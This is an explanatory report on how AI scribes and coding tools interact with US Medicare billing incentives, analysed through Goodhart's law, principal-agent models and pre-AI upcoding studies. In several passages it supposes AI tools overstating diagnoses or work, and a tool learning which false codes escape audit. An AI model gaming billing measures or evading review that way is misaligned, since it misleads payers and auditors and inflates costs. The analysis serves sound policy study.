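# When deployed AI optimizes revenue measures instead of the outcomes they stand for: the evidence from medical billing

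## How does a medical record become a payment?

Medical billing turns the record of a patient's illness and treatment into a claim for payment. In the United States, claims describe both with codes. A diagnosis code stands for a condition, such as type 2 diabetes, and comes from the ICD-10 catalogue (the International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision). A service code stands for something a clinician did, such as an office visit or an X-ray. The codes largely determine the price, and the payer, usually an insurer or a government program, seldom looks at the full medical record.

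A code is therefore a proxy. An insurer wants to pay for the care that a person in a given state of health needs, but it can count only the diagnoses and services on a claim, so it pays for those instead. Much of the time, the codes match the needed care well enough. However, the people who write the record can change the codes without any change in the patient or the care, and AI software now does part of that writing. It drafts notes, proposes codes and searches old records for diagnoses that nobody billed.

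Medicare is the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Its payments are the easiest to trace because it publishes its formulas and prices. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and clinicians directly. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a monthly sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. Medicare Advantage plans cover 35.5 million people, 55 percent of those eligible, according to MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

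### From the visit to the claim

After each appointment, there has to be a clinical note. Traditionally, the clinician jots things down during the visit and writes them up later. An AI scribe, software that listens to the visit and drafts the note, takes over most of that work. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), an overview by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, explains that these tools usually record in the background and use AI to turn the conversation into a written summary, which the clinician reviews for accuracy.

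Besides writing the note, some scribes draft orders and referral letters, look for possible diagnoses and risk factors, and suggest ICD-10 codes after the visit, according to a technology scan by ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department.

Next, a medical coder reads the note and other documentation and assigns the codes that go on the claim. An AI coding tool reads the same material and either proposes codes for the coder to approve or assigns them on its own. Tools that propose codes are already widely used, according to GAO, while those that work without a human coder are newer. The provider then submits the claim, and the payer applies its payment rules to the codes. The payer may pay, refuse or ask for the records, and it may audit the claim later.

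In Medicare Advantage, the insurer also reports diagnoses to the government, which often adds another step. The insurer can run a chart review, a search of past medical records for diagnoses that nobody submitted for payment. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, notes that insurers sometimes use AI tools for this. A chart review can in principle also remove codes that the record does not support, but an add-only review adds missing codes without removing unsupported ones. Insurers can also collect diagnoses through health risk assessments, which are questionnaires for members. A condition found this way counts toward payment even if the member had no treatment for it that year.

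At most steps in this chain, the party that gains from a code also produces the evidence for it. Some AI scribes do not store recordings or transcripts, according to GAO, so the note may be the only remaining account of what the doctor and patient said.

### Hospital stays: one diagnosis can double the price

For most hospital stays, traditional Medicare pays a single predetermined sum that depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). According to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, grouping software assigns the DRG based on the principal diagnosis (the main problem that required inpatient care), certain secondary diagnoses, the procedures, and the patient's age, sex and discharge status.

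Secondary diagnoses can greatly affect the payment. A claim can hold up to 24 of them, and CMS publishes lists of the ones that count as a complication or comorbidity (CC) or as a major one (MCC). A comorbidity is a condition the patient already had on admission, and a complication is one that developed during the stay. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025) gives 346 base DRGs for fiscal year 2026. Most split into two or three payment categories depending on whether the claim has a CC or an MCC, for a total of 772.

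Each category has a weight, the expected cost of treating its patients relative to the average across all stays. Leaving out local adjustments, the formula is:

payment = (operating base rate + capital base rate) × DRG weight

For fiscal year 2026, the operating rate, which covers labor and supplies, was $6,753. The capital rate, which covers costs such as rent and depreciation, was $524. Together they come to $7,277 for a stay of average weight in a hospital where local wages match the national average. Medicare adjusts the payment where wages differ, and it pays extra to teaching hospitals and hospitals with many low-income patients, and for exceptionally costly stays.

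When a hospital admits a patient with simple pneumonia, the stay falls into one of three DRGs under CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual*. The weights and average lengths of stay below come from Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing file, which reproduces the federal values for 2026. The payments are the weights multiplied by the base rates.

| Simple pneumonia | DRG | Weight | Average stay | Payment |
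|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CC or MCC | 195 | 0.6285 | 2.7 days | $4,573 |
| With a CC | 194 | 0.8059 | 3.4 days | $5,864 |
| With an MCC | 193 | 1.3144 | 4.9 days | $9,565 |

A CC adds about $1,290 to the payment for the plain case, and an MCC adds about $4,990, which is more than the entire payment for the plain case. A second MCC on the same claim does not raise the payment further, because the DRG depends only on whether the claim has at least one.

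The tiers are justified because a flat price would leave the hospitals that take the sickest patients short of money. Pneumonia patients with an MCC stay nearly twice as long on average as those with neither an MCC nor a CC. But Medicare bases the payment on the codes, not the length of the stay. A hospital receives the same $9,565 for a patient with an MCC on the claim who goes home after three days as for one who needs a week, unless the costs are high enough to trigger the extra payment for extraordinary stays.

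(Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, 2026. The same three pneumonia tiers continue in CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* for the year that followed. The base rates in the July final rule, as IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026) summarizes them, come to about 1.5 percent more in total. CMS issued a correction to that rule in September.)

The DRG is a proxy for how much care an illness of this kind and severity should require, and the hospital controls nearly all the evidence used to assign it. Its physicians order the tests and record the diagnoses, and its coders choose the codes. An AI coding tool can find a run of low oxygen readings that no one has linked to a diagnosis and prompt the physician to consider acute respiratory failure, which is an MCC. Whether the patient had that condition is a medical question, but the hospital whose staff answer it stands to gain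 thousands of dollars from the diagnosis.

### Office visits: levels and relative value units

Traditional Medicare pays clinicians for each service they provide. Its fee schedule covered about 9,000 types of service in 2024, according to MedPAC's *Physician and other health professional services* (2026). Office visits matter most for AI scribes. Two visits of the same length can carry different codes depending on their visit level (in full, the evaluation and management level), which runs from low to high complexity. Clinicians choose the level based on either the time they spent or the complexity of their medical decision-making, which depends on the number and seriousness of the problems they addressed, the data they reviewed, and the risk of the treatment.

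Every service code has a value in relative value units (RVUs), the unit in which Medicare weights physician services for payment. There are three parts, for the clinician's work, for the expense of running a practice and for malpractice insurance. Each part gets its own adjustment for local costs, a geographic practice cost index (GPCI). AMA's *Medicare physician payment schedule*, from the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organization, gives the sum:

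total RVUs = (work RVU × work GPCI) + (practice expense RVU × practice expense GPCI) + (malpractice RVU × malpractice GPCI)

Medicare then multiplies the total by a conversion factor, a dollar amount it resets every year, as KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* explains. It may also adjust the payment for other reasons, such as the site of the service or a shortage of clinicians in the area. The 2026 conversion factor is $33.56 for clinicians who take part in qualified alternative payment models, according to Becker's *Physicians’ wRVU problem, by the numbers*.

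So a visit code worth one more RVU pays about $34 more. That is small compared with the pneumonia case, but it adds up because visits are so common. A practice that bills one extra RVU on each of a thousand visits a year collects about $33,560 more.

The visit level is a proxy for the work the visit took, and the evidence for that work is mostly the clinician's own note. A note written from memory at the end of a busy day leaves things out. Suppose a patient with knee pain also mentions poor sleep, and the doctor spends two minutes on it. A hurried note may record only the knee pain, while a scribe's draft may record both problems, which can help to support a higher level. If the doctor did address the sleep problem, the fuller note is more accurate. But if the patient mentioned it and the conversation moved on, a draft that lists it among the problems addressed overstates the work, and the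 doctor has to catch that in review.

### Medicare Advantage: paying for expected illness

Medicare Advantage plans get the same monthly payment for a member whether that member uses many services or none, as Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Advantage (MA)* (2026) explains. With one flat sum for everybody, an insurer would do best by enrolling healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Risk adjustment is the remedy: Medicare pays an insurer more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. In the short form that MedPAC (2026) uses for a plan as a whole:

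payment to plan = base rate × average risk score

To set the base rate, each plan bids the amount it would need to cover an average beneficiary, and CMS compares the bid with a benchmark that depends on traditional Medicare's spending in the area and on the plan's quality rating. The lower of the two becomes the base rate. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) reports that a plan that bids below its benchmark also gets a rebate of 50 to 70 percent of the gap between its bid and a risk-adjusted benchmark, and must spend the rebate on extra benefits for members.

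CMS computes a risk score for each member from age, sex, recorded diagnoses and a few other characteristics, such as disability. Each factor has a coefficient, and CMS adds the coefficients together. KFF gives the example of an imaginary Mr. Smith, aged 73, who has diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member.

Mr. Smith's score starts at 0.396 because he is a man aged 70 to 74. Diabetes with chronic complications adds 0.166, heart failure adds 0.360, and the combination of the two adds another 0.112, for a total of 1.034. (KFF's page lists 0.336 for heart failure, but its total is correct only with 0.360.) CMS then divides by 1.067, a normalization factor that keeps the average score at 1, and subtracts 5.9 percent to offset plans' heavier coding. The result is 0.912, and the plan receives $10,943 for the year.

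Then the plan runs a chart review and finds that Mr. Smith also meets the definition of morbid obesity. That diagnosis adds 0.186, so the sum becomes 1.220 and the final score 1.076. Adding this one diagnosis to the data file raises the yearly payment by $1,968, or 18 percent, to $12,911. Under the formula, the plan receives the increase whether or not it does anything about Mr. Smith's weight.

The risk score stands in for the cost of the care a member will probably need. Control over the evidence is more spread out than in a hospital, because doctors write the diagnoses but the insurer gathers and submits them, and can look for more. Traditional Medicare gives doctors no comparable reason to look for more diagnoses, since they need only those that support the services they bill.

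That difference matters because CMS estimates the coefficients from patients in traditional Medicare. The 0.186 for morbid obesity is the average extra spending on the patients whose doctors coded it. Many other patients presumably have the condition but not the code, and their costs end up in other coefficients, such as those for age and sex. A plan that finds and codes every case is paid the 0.186 on top of coefficients that already include part of the cost. The payment for Mr. Smith is therefore higher than the model's logic supports, even though his diagnosis is correct.

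### Coding intensity, upcoding and undercoding

Coding intensity is how much illness or work the codes record for comparable patients, whether or not the coding is warranted. Upcoding means submitting a code that pays more than the patient's condition or the service supports. Undercoding means leaving out a real condition or service, or recording it at too low a level. Mr. Smith's plan raised its coding intensity without upcoding. According to KFF, higher coding intensity "is not necessarily fraudulent", though fraud can contribute to it.

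The distinction is easy to miss in billing totals. Say a hospital treats 100 pneumonia patients with a CC or an MCC each winter. The winter before it installs an AI coding tool, 40 of them are coded in the MCC tier, and the winter after, 50 are. At the 2026 rates, those ten stays bring in about $37,000 more. Three different explanations would produce the same billing data. The tool may have found ten cases of respiratory failure that busy physicians had treated but not written down, in which case the old bills were too low. It may have added the diagnosis for ten people whose oxygen dipped for a few minutes. Or the patients may have been sicker that winter, in which case coding intensity in the strict sense did not rise.

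Telling them apart requires evidence about the patients themselves. The direct method is clinical validation, which checks whether a patient met the medical criteria for a coded diagnosis. An indirect sign is a treatment mismatch, in which coded severity rises without the treatment that such severity normally brings. For example, if ten more patients have respiratory failure, the use of oxygen therapy and intensive care should also rise.

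Hospitals rely on this ambiguity, with some justification. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls the claim that AI tools have increased coding intensity unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an aging patient population. Aging could help explain a rise in raw totals, but it explains less when the comparison is between patients of the same age and condition, as a measure of coding intensity is supposed to ensure. The association also cites hospitals' legal, ethical and contractual duties to code properly, which are a reason to expect accurate codes but don't show how accurate the codes are.

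MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) finds that higher coding intensity in private plans makes Medicare pay them too much, whatever the cause. The reason is much the same as in Mr. Smith's case. The report also finds that the available data are often not enough to separate the factors behind the higher intensity. The cause still matters a great deal for deciding whether anybody did something wrong, and whether an AI tool is correcting the record or inflating it.

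### How widely clinicians and insurers use these tools

In American Medical Association surveys cited by GAO, the share of clinicians who use AI to help with documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. The surveys group scribes with coding tools, and because they count clinicians, they do not show what share of visits or claims involves the software. They may also miss much of hospital coding, where the user is a coder in a billing office, not a clinician.

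Less data is available for insurers. KFF found that chart reviews add diagnoses that raise the payment for one in six Medicare Advantage members, but it did not separate reviews that used AI from those done by hand.

AI scribes appeal to clinicians partly because they save time. In one study that GAO mentions, clinicians who used them spent 20 percent less time on documentation, about two minutes per appointment. US clinicians average seven hours of administrative work a week. One developer reports that its own coding software reached more than 95 percent accuracy at a five-hospital health system and cut the emergency departments' coding costs by over $1 million a year, but GAO found few independent studies of how accurate any of these tools are. GAO says their mistakes could lead to overpayment or underpayment. It also says that even a tool that makes no mistakes could raise health spending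 if it captures more diagnoses and services than people did without it.

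## Why does paying for codes pull them away from patients' real condition?

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. People usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In billing, the regularity is that patients with more recorded diagnoses cost more to treat. Medicare based its prices on that pattern, which gave hospitals and insurers a new reason to record diagnoses, apart from treating patients.

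Goodhart's law does not specify how targeting a measure breaks its link to the outcome it stands for. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms, which often operate together. Each has a counterpart in medical billing.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Regressional Goodhart can occur even when no one misbehaves. A proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest proxy values also selects for large errors. Suppose an insurer's software scores 10,000 old charts for signs of unrecorded heart failure and passes the top 200 to a reviewer. Some of those charts belong to very ill patients, while others scored high because of a faulty reading or a phrase copied from an old note. If real severity and error follow bell curves of equal width, patients whose charts score two points above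 average are, on average, only one point above average in severity. A payer that knows how noisy the measure is can discount for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails outside it. Mr. Smith's morbid obesity is an example, because its coefficient came from traditional Medicare, where doctors search less hard for diagnoses than his plan did. Geruso and Layton (2015) found in *Upcoding* that members of private Medicare plans have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. CMS makes an offsetting cut of 5.9 percent, which is the same for plans that code sparingly and plans that search every chart.

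In causal Goodhart, the party that holds the goal breaks the link between the goal and the measure by intervening on the measure. For example, a hospital might assign nurses to wards by the coded severity of each ward's patients, then tell its coders to query every low oxygen reading. Coded severity would rise most on the wards that monitor oxygen most closely, and the hospital could no longer use it to tell where nurses are needed.

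Adversarial Goodhart involves two parties with different goals. The usual illustration is the cobra effect, in which British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, a regulator rewards a measure, and the agent finds and changes another cause of that measure, one that had been constant or unnoticed. In billing, that other cause is how hard anyone searches the record and how generously they read it. *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025) cites one of the plainest cases, which involved no subtle reading. The hospital company Columbia/HCA settled a lawsuit in 2000 over billing simple pneumonia as severe pneumonia.

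In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Leder-Luis and Malani class upcoding as a transfer, in which the patient gets the right care and the insurer pays too much for it. On that view, upcoding looks like the weak form, but only as long as the coding takes nothing away from the care.

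### When the payer can measure only part of the job

Economists study this kind of problem with models of a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and clear writing. The model supports the critics under certain conditions, because a reward for one task also draws attention away from the others.

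Suppose the payer can measure task 1 but not task 2. If noise in the measure costs nothing, the best reward for a unit of task 1 is

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the payer. C₁₂ is how much the agent's cost of doing more of one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much the cost of doing more of task 2 rises with effort on task 2 itself. Suppose an extra unit of documentation (task 1) is worth 1, an extra unit of attention to the patient (task 2) is worth 2, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half. The best reward for documentation is then zero, even though documentation is useful and the payer can measure it perfectly.

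If an AI scribe writes the note, documentation takes less of the doctor's attention away from the patient, so C₁₂ falls and the case against rewarding documentation weakens. But the scribe may also make it easier to raise the measure without doing any of the work it is meant to reflect. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that if agents can spend resources on manipulating the measure, the best reward has to balance that waste against the real effort the reward encourages.

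They show that the best way to pay a home-remodeling contractor is a flat fee with no bonus, if part of the job is both essential and impossible to measure and the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for the fee alone. Any bonus would draw all the contractor's attention to the measured part.

Health insurers can't copy this without penalizing hospitals that take the sickest people. But once payments vary with severity, somebody has to check the severity. Mougeot and Naegelen (2018) proved that without audits, no payment scheme under which severe cases get more intensive treatment can rule out upcoding.

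*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker 1992) considers the more general case of a contract that pays for something other than what the principal wants. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best effort, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. In the model, a measure works well as a basis for payment when the actions that raise it also raise the goal, however well the two agree in past data. Recorded diagnoses can predict next year's costs well across millions of patients, yet adding a diagnosis to a patient's file does not make that patient more expensive to treat. A good predictor can therefore be a badly distorted basis for payment. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a measure. The distinction matters for risk scores because larger datasets can reduce their noise without changing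 their distortion.

### How much unsupported coding pays

A small model shows how the price, the cost of coding and the penalties interact. Suppose a hospital adds c unsupported codes a year, and each brings in R dollars. Finding them and writing them up costs (k/2)c². The cost rises faster than the number of codes because the easy candidates come first. An auditor catches any given code with probability p, and a caught code costs the hospital F, which is the repayment plus any penalty. The yearly gain is

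gain = Rc − (k/2)c² − pFc

One more code adds R in revenue, kc in work and pF in expected penalties. The hospital gains the most at the point where R = kc + pF, so the optimum is

c* = (R − pF) / k

This holds when R is greater than pF. Otherwise even the first unsupported code loses money, and c* is zero.

Suppose R is $1,000 and p is 5 percent. If k is $10, the tenth unsupported code costs about $100 in work and the hundredth costs about $1,000.

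| Cost of a caught code (F) | Expected penalty per code (pF) | c* if k = $10 | c* if k = $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (repayment only) | $50 | 95 | 190 |
| $3,000 | $150 | 85 | 170 |
| $10,000 | $500 | 50 | 100 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the hospital only has to give the money back, F equals R, and unsupported coding is profitable whenever p, the chance of detection, is below 1. The hospital would still profit even if an auditor caught nine unsupported codes in ten. With a 5 percent chance of detection, F has to reach $20,000, twenty times the value of the code, before the hospital stops unsupported coding altogether.

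Halving k doubles the number of unsupported codes at every penalty that doesn't stop them entirely. A payer would have to raise F from $1,000 to $10,500 to bring a hospital using the cheaper method back from 190 unsupported codes to 95. In the repayment-only row, the hospital's yearly spending on this coding doubles from about $45,000 to about $90,000 with the cheaper method, because it does so much more of it. None of that money goes to care, so upcoding wastes money as well as transferring it.

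Leder-Luis and Malani apply Gary Becker's economic theory of crime to healthcare. On this theory, a provider that considers only money will upcode more when the expected penalty is low. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) use a similar model for Medicare insurers, in which an insurer gains from the diagnoses it reports but bears a cost that grows with the gap between reported and true rates.

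### What AI may change

The most direct effect is on k. A human coder may have to read a long chart to find one abnormal value, while software can check every value in every chart. *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, makes this argument about secondary diagnoses that "may be derived from single laboratory values", which the association considers particularly easy for AI to detect. The association's members pay these bills, so it has an interest in the argument, but the mechanism is plausible. It also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's point that Goodhart effects matter more as more optimizing power goes into the proxy.

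Software may also spread errors more widely than a careless human coder, who affects one hospital. If a vendor sets its software's threshold for acute kidney injury too low, and the software adds 50 unsupported codes at each of the 200 hospitals that use it, that one mistake produces 10,000 unsupported codes.

This could raise or lower p. An auditor who finds that threshold at one hospital knows where to look at the other 199, and the software's logs might show which codes it proposed. But a fluent note that mentions each criterion for a diagnosis gives a reviewer less to object to. Shared errors are also harder to spot by comparing hospitals. Chang and colleagues point out that searching for outliers works only when inflated values look unusual, so it fails when inflation is common.

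The value of p also varies by code. In *The Effects of Audits and Fines on Upcoding in Neonatology*, Groß, Jürges and Wiesen (2020) had people in a laboratory play obstetric staff who report newborns' birth weights and earn more for some weights than for others. Audits significantly reduced false reports only when they came with fines. But when audits became more frequent, participants made more of the false reports that no audit could detect. An AI tool that learned which codes pass review could produce the same shift without anyone deciding on it.

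### Why nobody has to intend it

In the model, the hospital chooses c, but the same result can come from staff who never choose to upcode. Suppose a coding tool misses 100 real diagnoses a month and adds 100 unsupported ones. Missed diagnoses lose the hospital money, so the billing office looks for them and fixes 80. Nobody has a comparable reason to look for the unsupported ones, and the office fixes only 20. That leaves 80 unsupported codes and 20 missing ones, so the bills are too high even though the tool erred equally in both directions and every correction was honest.

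*Buying efficiency* (Spika and Zweifel, 2019) models a hospital in which the chief physician and the management can each upcode, so the distortion accumulates. AI may add more layers if a scribe overstates the patient's condition in its draft, a coding tool interprets that draft in favor of higher-paying codes, and a reviewer has too little time to correct either.

*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies that make billing tools blame the billing system, not AI. They are right about where the incentive comes from, since R is the payer's price, but the tools still make a difference because a lower k raises c* at any given price. Lack of intent is also not always a legal defense. According to Leder-Luis and Malani, the standard for some billing requirements is recklessness, and a provider may be liable for what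 it should have known.

### Where the model is too simple

The government rarely prosecutes, so the formula predicts a great deal of fraud, and Leder-Luis and Malani ask why providers don't commit more. Some scholars they cite stress prices and payment rules, while the legal scholar David Hyman stresses social norms. German hospitals offer a test, because their payment for a newborn depends partly on birth weight. *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat* estimates that hospitals upcoded at least 12,000 preterm infants, and that this upcoding was worth over €100 million. It also reports that staff did not upcode every infant they could have, and that they did it more for infants in poor health, whose care would cost more.

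Norms of this kind act like an extra cost m for each unsupported code, so that c* = (R − pF − m)/k. The German pattern suggests that m is smaller when a false entry brings the payment closer to what the care will cost. It may also be smaller for a clinician who accepts a suggested diagnosis than for one who has to invent it. For a coding tool, m is zero unless its developers build in an equivalent penalty.

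Undercoding is another complication, because a lower k also makes it cheaper to find real diagnoses that nobody recorded, and the payer sees only the total. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, who concedes that there "may be an element of correct coding" in the rising severity hospitals report but thinks upcoding with the help of technology is more likely.

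Chang and colleagues prove that billing data alone cannot determine how willing an insurer is to inflate the rates of illness it reports. In their example, 5 percent of one insurer's members have a condition, but the insurer reports 10 percent. At a second insurer, 12 percent have it, and the insurer reports about 14 percent. The first insurer doubles the true rate, yet a calculation using only the reported rates makes the second look more willing to inflate.

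The formula also leaves out fixed costs, such as a license fee. In the repayment-only case, halving k raises the hospital's yearly gain by about $45,000, so unsupported codes alone would not justify a license that cost more than that. Time savings and correctly recovered codes may still justify it. Once the hospital has bought the license, the fee does not affect how many codes it adds.

Finally, raising the penalty F or cutting the payment R has side effects. Kuhn and Siciliani (2008), in *Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care*, model a provider that can increase its reported activity through better quality or through manipulation. The price rewards both, so a lower price can discourage good care along with false codes. Penalties can also discourage correct coding when auditors make mistakes. If auditors wrongly reject one supported code in twenty, the $20,000 penalty that stops unsupported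 coding also cancels the expected $1,000 from a correct code, and the hospital is better off leaving a real illness off the bill.

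## Did institutions inflate billing codes before AI?

Hospitals and insurers were recording more illness in response to Medicare's prices decades before they had AI tools. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a rule changes the payment for a code while patients' health stays about the same. If the codes recorded then change, sicker patients are an unlikely explanation.

### Hospitals followed the price

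In the 1980s, many of Medicare's DRGs came in pairs, with a higher payment for patients who had a complication or comorbidity. Patients over 69 automatically went into the higher-paying group until Medicare dropped the age rule in 1988. The patients who still qualified were sicker on average, so the payment for that group rose. The gap between the two payments widened a lot for some conditions and hardly at all for others.

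*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny 2005) used those differences as an experiment. The reform, more than thirty years before AI scribes, brought large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. This was a treatment mismatch, because Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the newly lucrative diagnoses or treated those patients more intensively or better.

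Billing data can't show which of the added codes were false. Before 1988 a complication in a 75-year-old made no difference to the DRG, so hospitals had little reason to record it. Afterwards they had a reason to, and some of the added codes must have described real complications that would previously have gone unrecorded. Honest coding could also explain why coding rose most where the price rose most, since a scrupulous hospital with limited staff would search hardest for real complications where they paid best.

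Pneumonia billing shows more clearly which hospitals upcoded. A hospital could bill a lung infection as ordinary pneumonia or as a "respiratory infection", which was often hard to tell apart from pneumonia and paid about $2,000 more. *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) compared hospitals by type of owner. According to its working-paper version, *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, the share of these patients in the most expensive DRG rose between 1989 and 1996 by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 points at hospitals that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit. At a converted hospital with 300 such patients a year, a 37-point rise would mean 111 more patients in the top category and about $222,000 in extra revenue.

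There was also some evidence that upcoding spread from for-profit to not-for-profit hospitals. In markets with many for-profit hospitals, not-for-profit hospitals upcoded almost as much as the for-profit ones. After 1996, amid lawsuits and bad publicity, the share of patients coded to the expensive DRG fell significantly.

Of the hospital studies, this one comes closest to showing upcoding in the strict sense. Changes in patients' health are unlikely to explain why higher-paying codes increased most at hospitals that had just changed owners, then declined when prosecutors began investigating. But nobody reread the charts for this study either, and the conversion figure may partly reflect selection, since a buyer looking for revenue would favor a hospital whose coding left room to grow. Some of the drop after 1996 could also have come from hospitals that feared prosecution and stopped using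 codes they were entitled to.

### Hospitals also left money on the table

Before AI, hospitals did not collect all the revenue that more detailed coding could bring, which left room for AI to add more. *Adoption and learning across hospitals* (Sacarny, 2018) examined a change in 2008, when Medicare stopped paying extra for a vague diagnosis of heart failure. To get the higher payment, hospitals had to record the type, for instance whether the heart was failing to pump or failing to fill, and whether the condition was acute or chronic. Always specifying the type could raise a hospital's Medicare revenue by over 2 percent, but hospitals captured only around half of that gain.

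For a hospital with $100 million in Medicare revenue, that leaves about $1 million a year uncollected because the records lack a few words that a cardiologist could often supply from a test already in the chart. Doctors had to add those words, but the extra money went to the hospital. Many doctors practice at more than one hospital, so Sacarny could compare how the same doctor documented heart failure in different places. Differences in hospitals' ability to get the documentation from their doctors accounted for four-fifths of the variation in uptake. Hospitals with electronic records tended to do better. So did hospitals whose heart attack patients were more likely to survive, which suggests that good documentation can reflect good management as well as greed.

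Most of the missing heart failure codes were presumably correct, so this is mainly evidence of undercoding. It is a limited guide to upcoding, because a hospital that is slow to record a real diagnosis may not be slow to invent one. Still, it indicates how much friction held back human coding. An AI coding tool that reads the heart scan and drafts the missing words for the doctor to approve removes most of that friction, for both supported and unsupported codes.

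### Electronic health records, the closest precedent

Most American hospitals went through a smaller version of this when they replaced paper charts with electronic health records during the 2000s and 2010s, with federal subsidies from 2009 on. The new systems had templates that fill in a normal examination at a click, a copy function that carries yesterday's diagnoses into today's note, and prompts that ask for a more specific code. All of these reduce the work of documenting an illness (k in the earlier model). As with AI, hospitals could use these features to record true diagnoses they would otherwise have missed or to inflate the bill.

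Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014, *Health Affairs*) found no sign that adopting electronic records increased hospitals' Medicare payments. They compared hospitals that had recently adopted electronic records with similar hospitals that had not. Recorded severity and Medicare payments rose at about the same pace in both groups.

Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022), in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, reached a different answer by considering whether Medicare's recovery auditors were active. These auditors are contractors who review past claims and keep a share of the money they recover. The program started in a few states and later went national, so some hospitals adopted electronic records while auditors were active in their state and others adopted them while auditors were not. Adoption raised what hospitals collected from Medicare where auditors were not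 active, and the auditors' presence weakened this effect.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Recovery auditors were working across the country by about 2010, so a comparison of hospitals that adopted around then mostly covers places where, according to the later study, adoption should have little effect. Averaging can also hide a difference. Suppose adoption raises payments by 3 percent at the third of hospitals without auditors and by nothing at the rest. The average effect is then 1 percent, which is easy to miss when hospitals' payments vary by much more than that from year to year for other reasons. Hospitals that kept their paper charts also faced the 2008 reform and had the same reason to hire more coders, so comparing the two groups measures only what the software added.

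This reading is an inference from the timing, and neither study checked whether patients had the coded diagnoses. An effect that shrinks under audit suggests upcoding, but audited hospitals may also drop correct codes that are tedious to defend. In the model, the records lowered k while the auditors raised p, the chance of detection, and the net effect depended on both. A study of AI tools could likewise report "no effect" if it pooled hospitals under very different levels of scrutiny.

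### Insurers in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage involves the largest sums. Simple comparisons also mislead most easily there, because people who choose a private plan differ from those who stay in traditional Medicare. Geruso and Layton, whose estimate of 6 to 16 percent higher risk scores was cited earlier, avoided this problem by studying whole markets. Someone who switches to a private plan is still part of the area's Medicare population, so if switching only reshuffles the same people, the average risk score across both programs should not change.

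Suppose a county's average risk score is 1.00 and a tenth of its beneficiaries move to private plans. If the plans code them as before, the average stays at 1.00, even if all the switchers are unusually healthy. If the plans' coding raises the switchers' scores by 10 percent, the average rises to about 1.01. Risk scores did rise as private plans gained market share, and worsening health did not explain the increase. According to MedPAC, this study found that scores grew about 6 percent faster in private plans than in traditional Medicare in a member's first year and about 2 percent faster in the second.

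The design fails if private plans grew fastest where people were getting sicker in ways the researchers couldn't see. It also counts a correct extra diagnosis the same as an invented one.

Geruso and Layton found that coding intensity was higher where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, and UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) adds that scores were highest at insurers owned by physicians. Ownership is one way to solve the problem Sacarny described, that the party that gets the money needs the cooperation of the doctor who writes the record. MedPAC's report includes a more recent study by Meyers and colleagues (2025), which followed physicians who joined corporate primary care practices. The risk scores of their Medicare Advantage patients were 25 percent higher after two years and 35 percent higher after five. The patients did not use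 more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

### MedPAC's current estimate

MedPAC now estimates coding intensity every year with a ratio of two ratios:

coding intensity = (MA diagnosis score ÷ traditional diagnosis score) ÷ (MA demographic score ÷ traditional demographic score)

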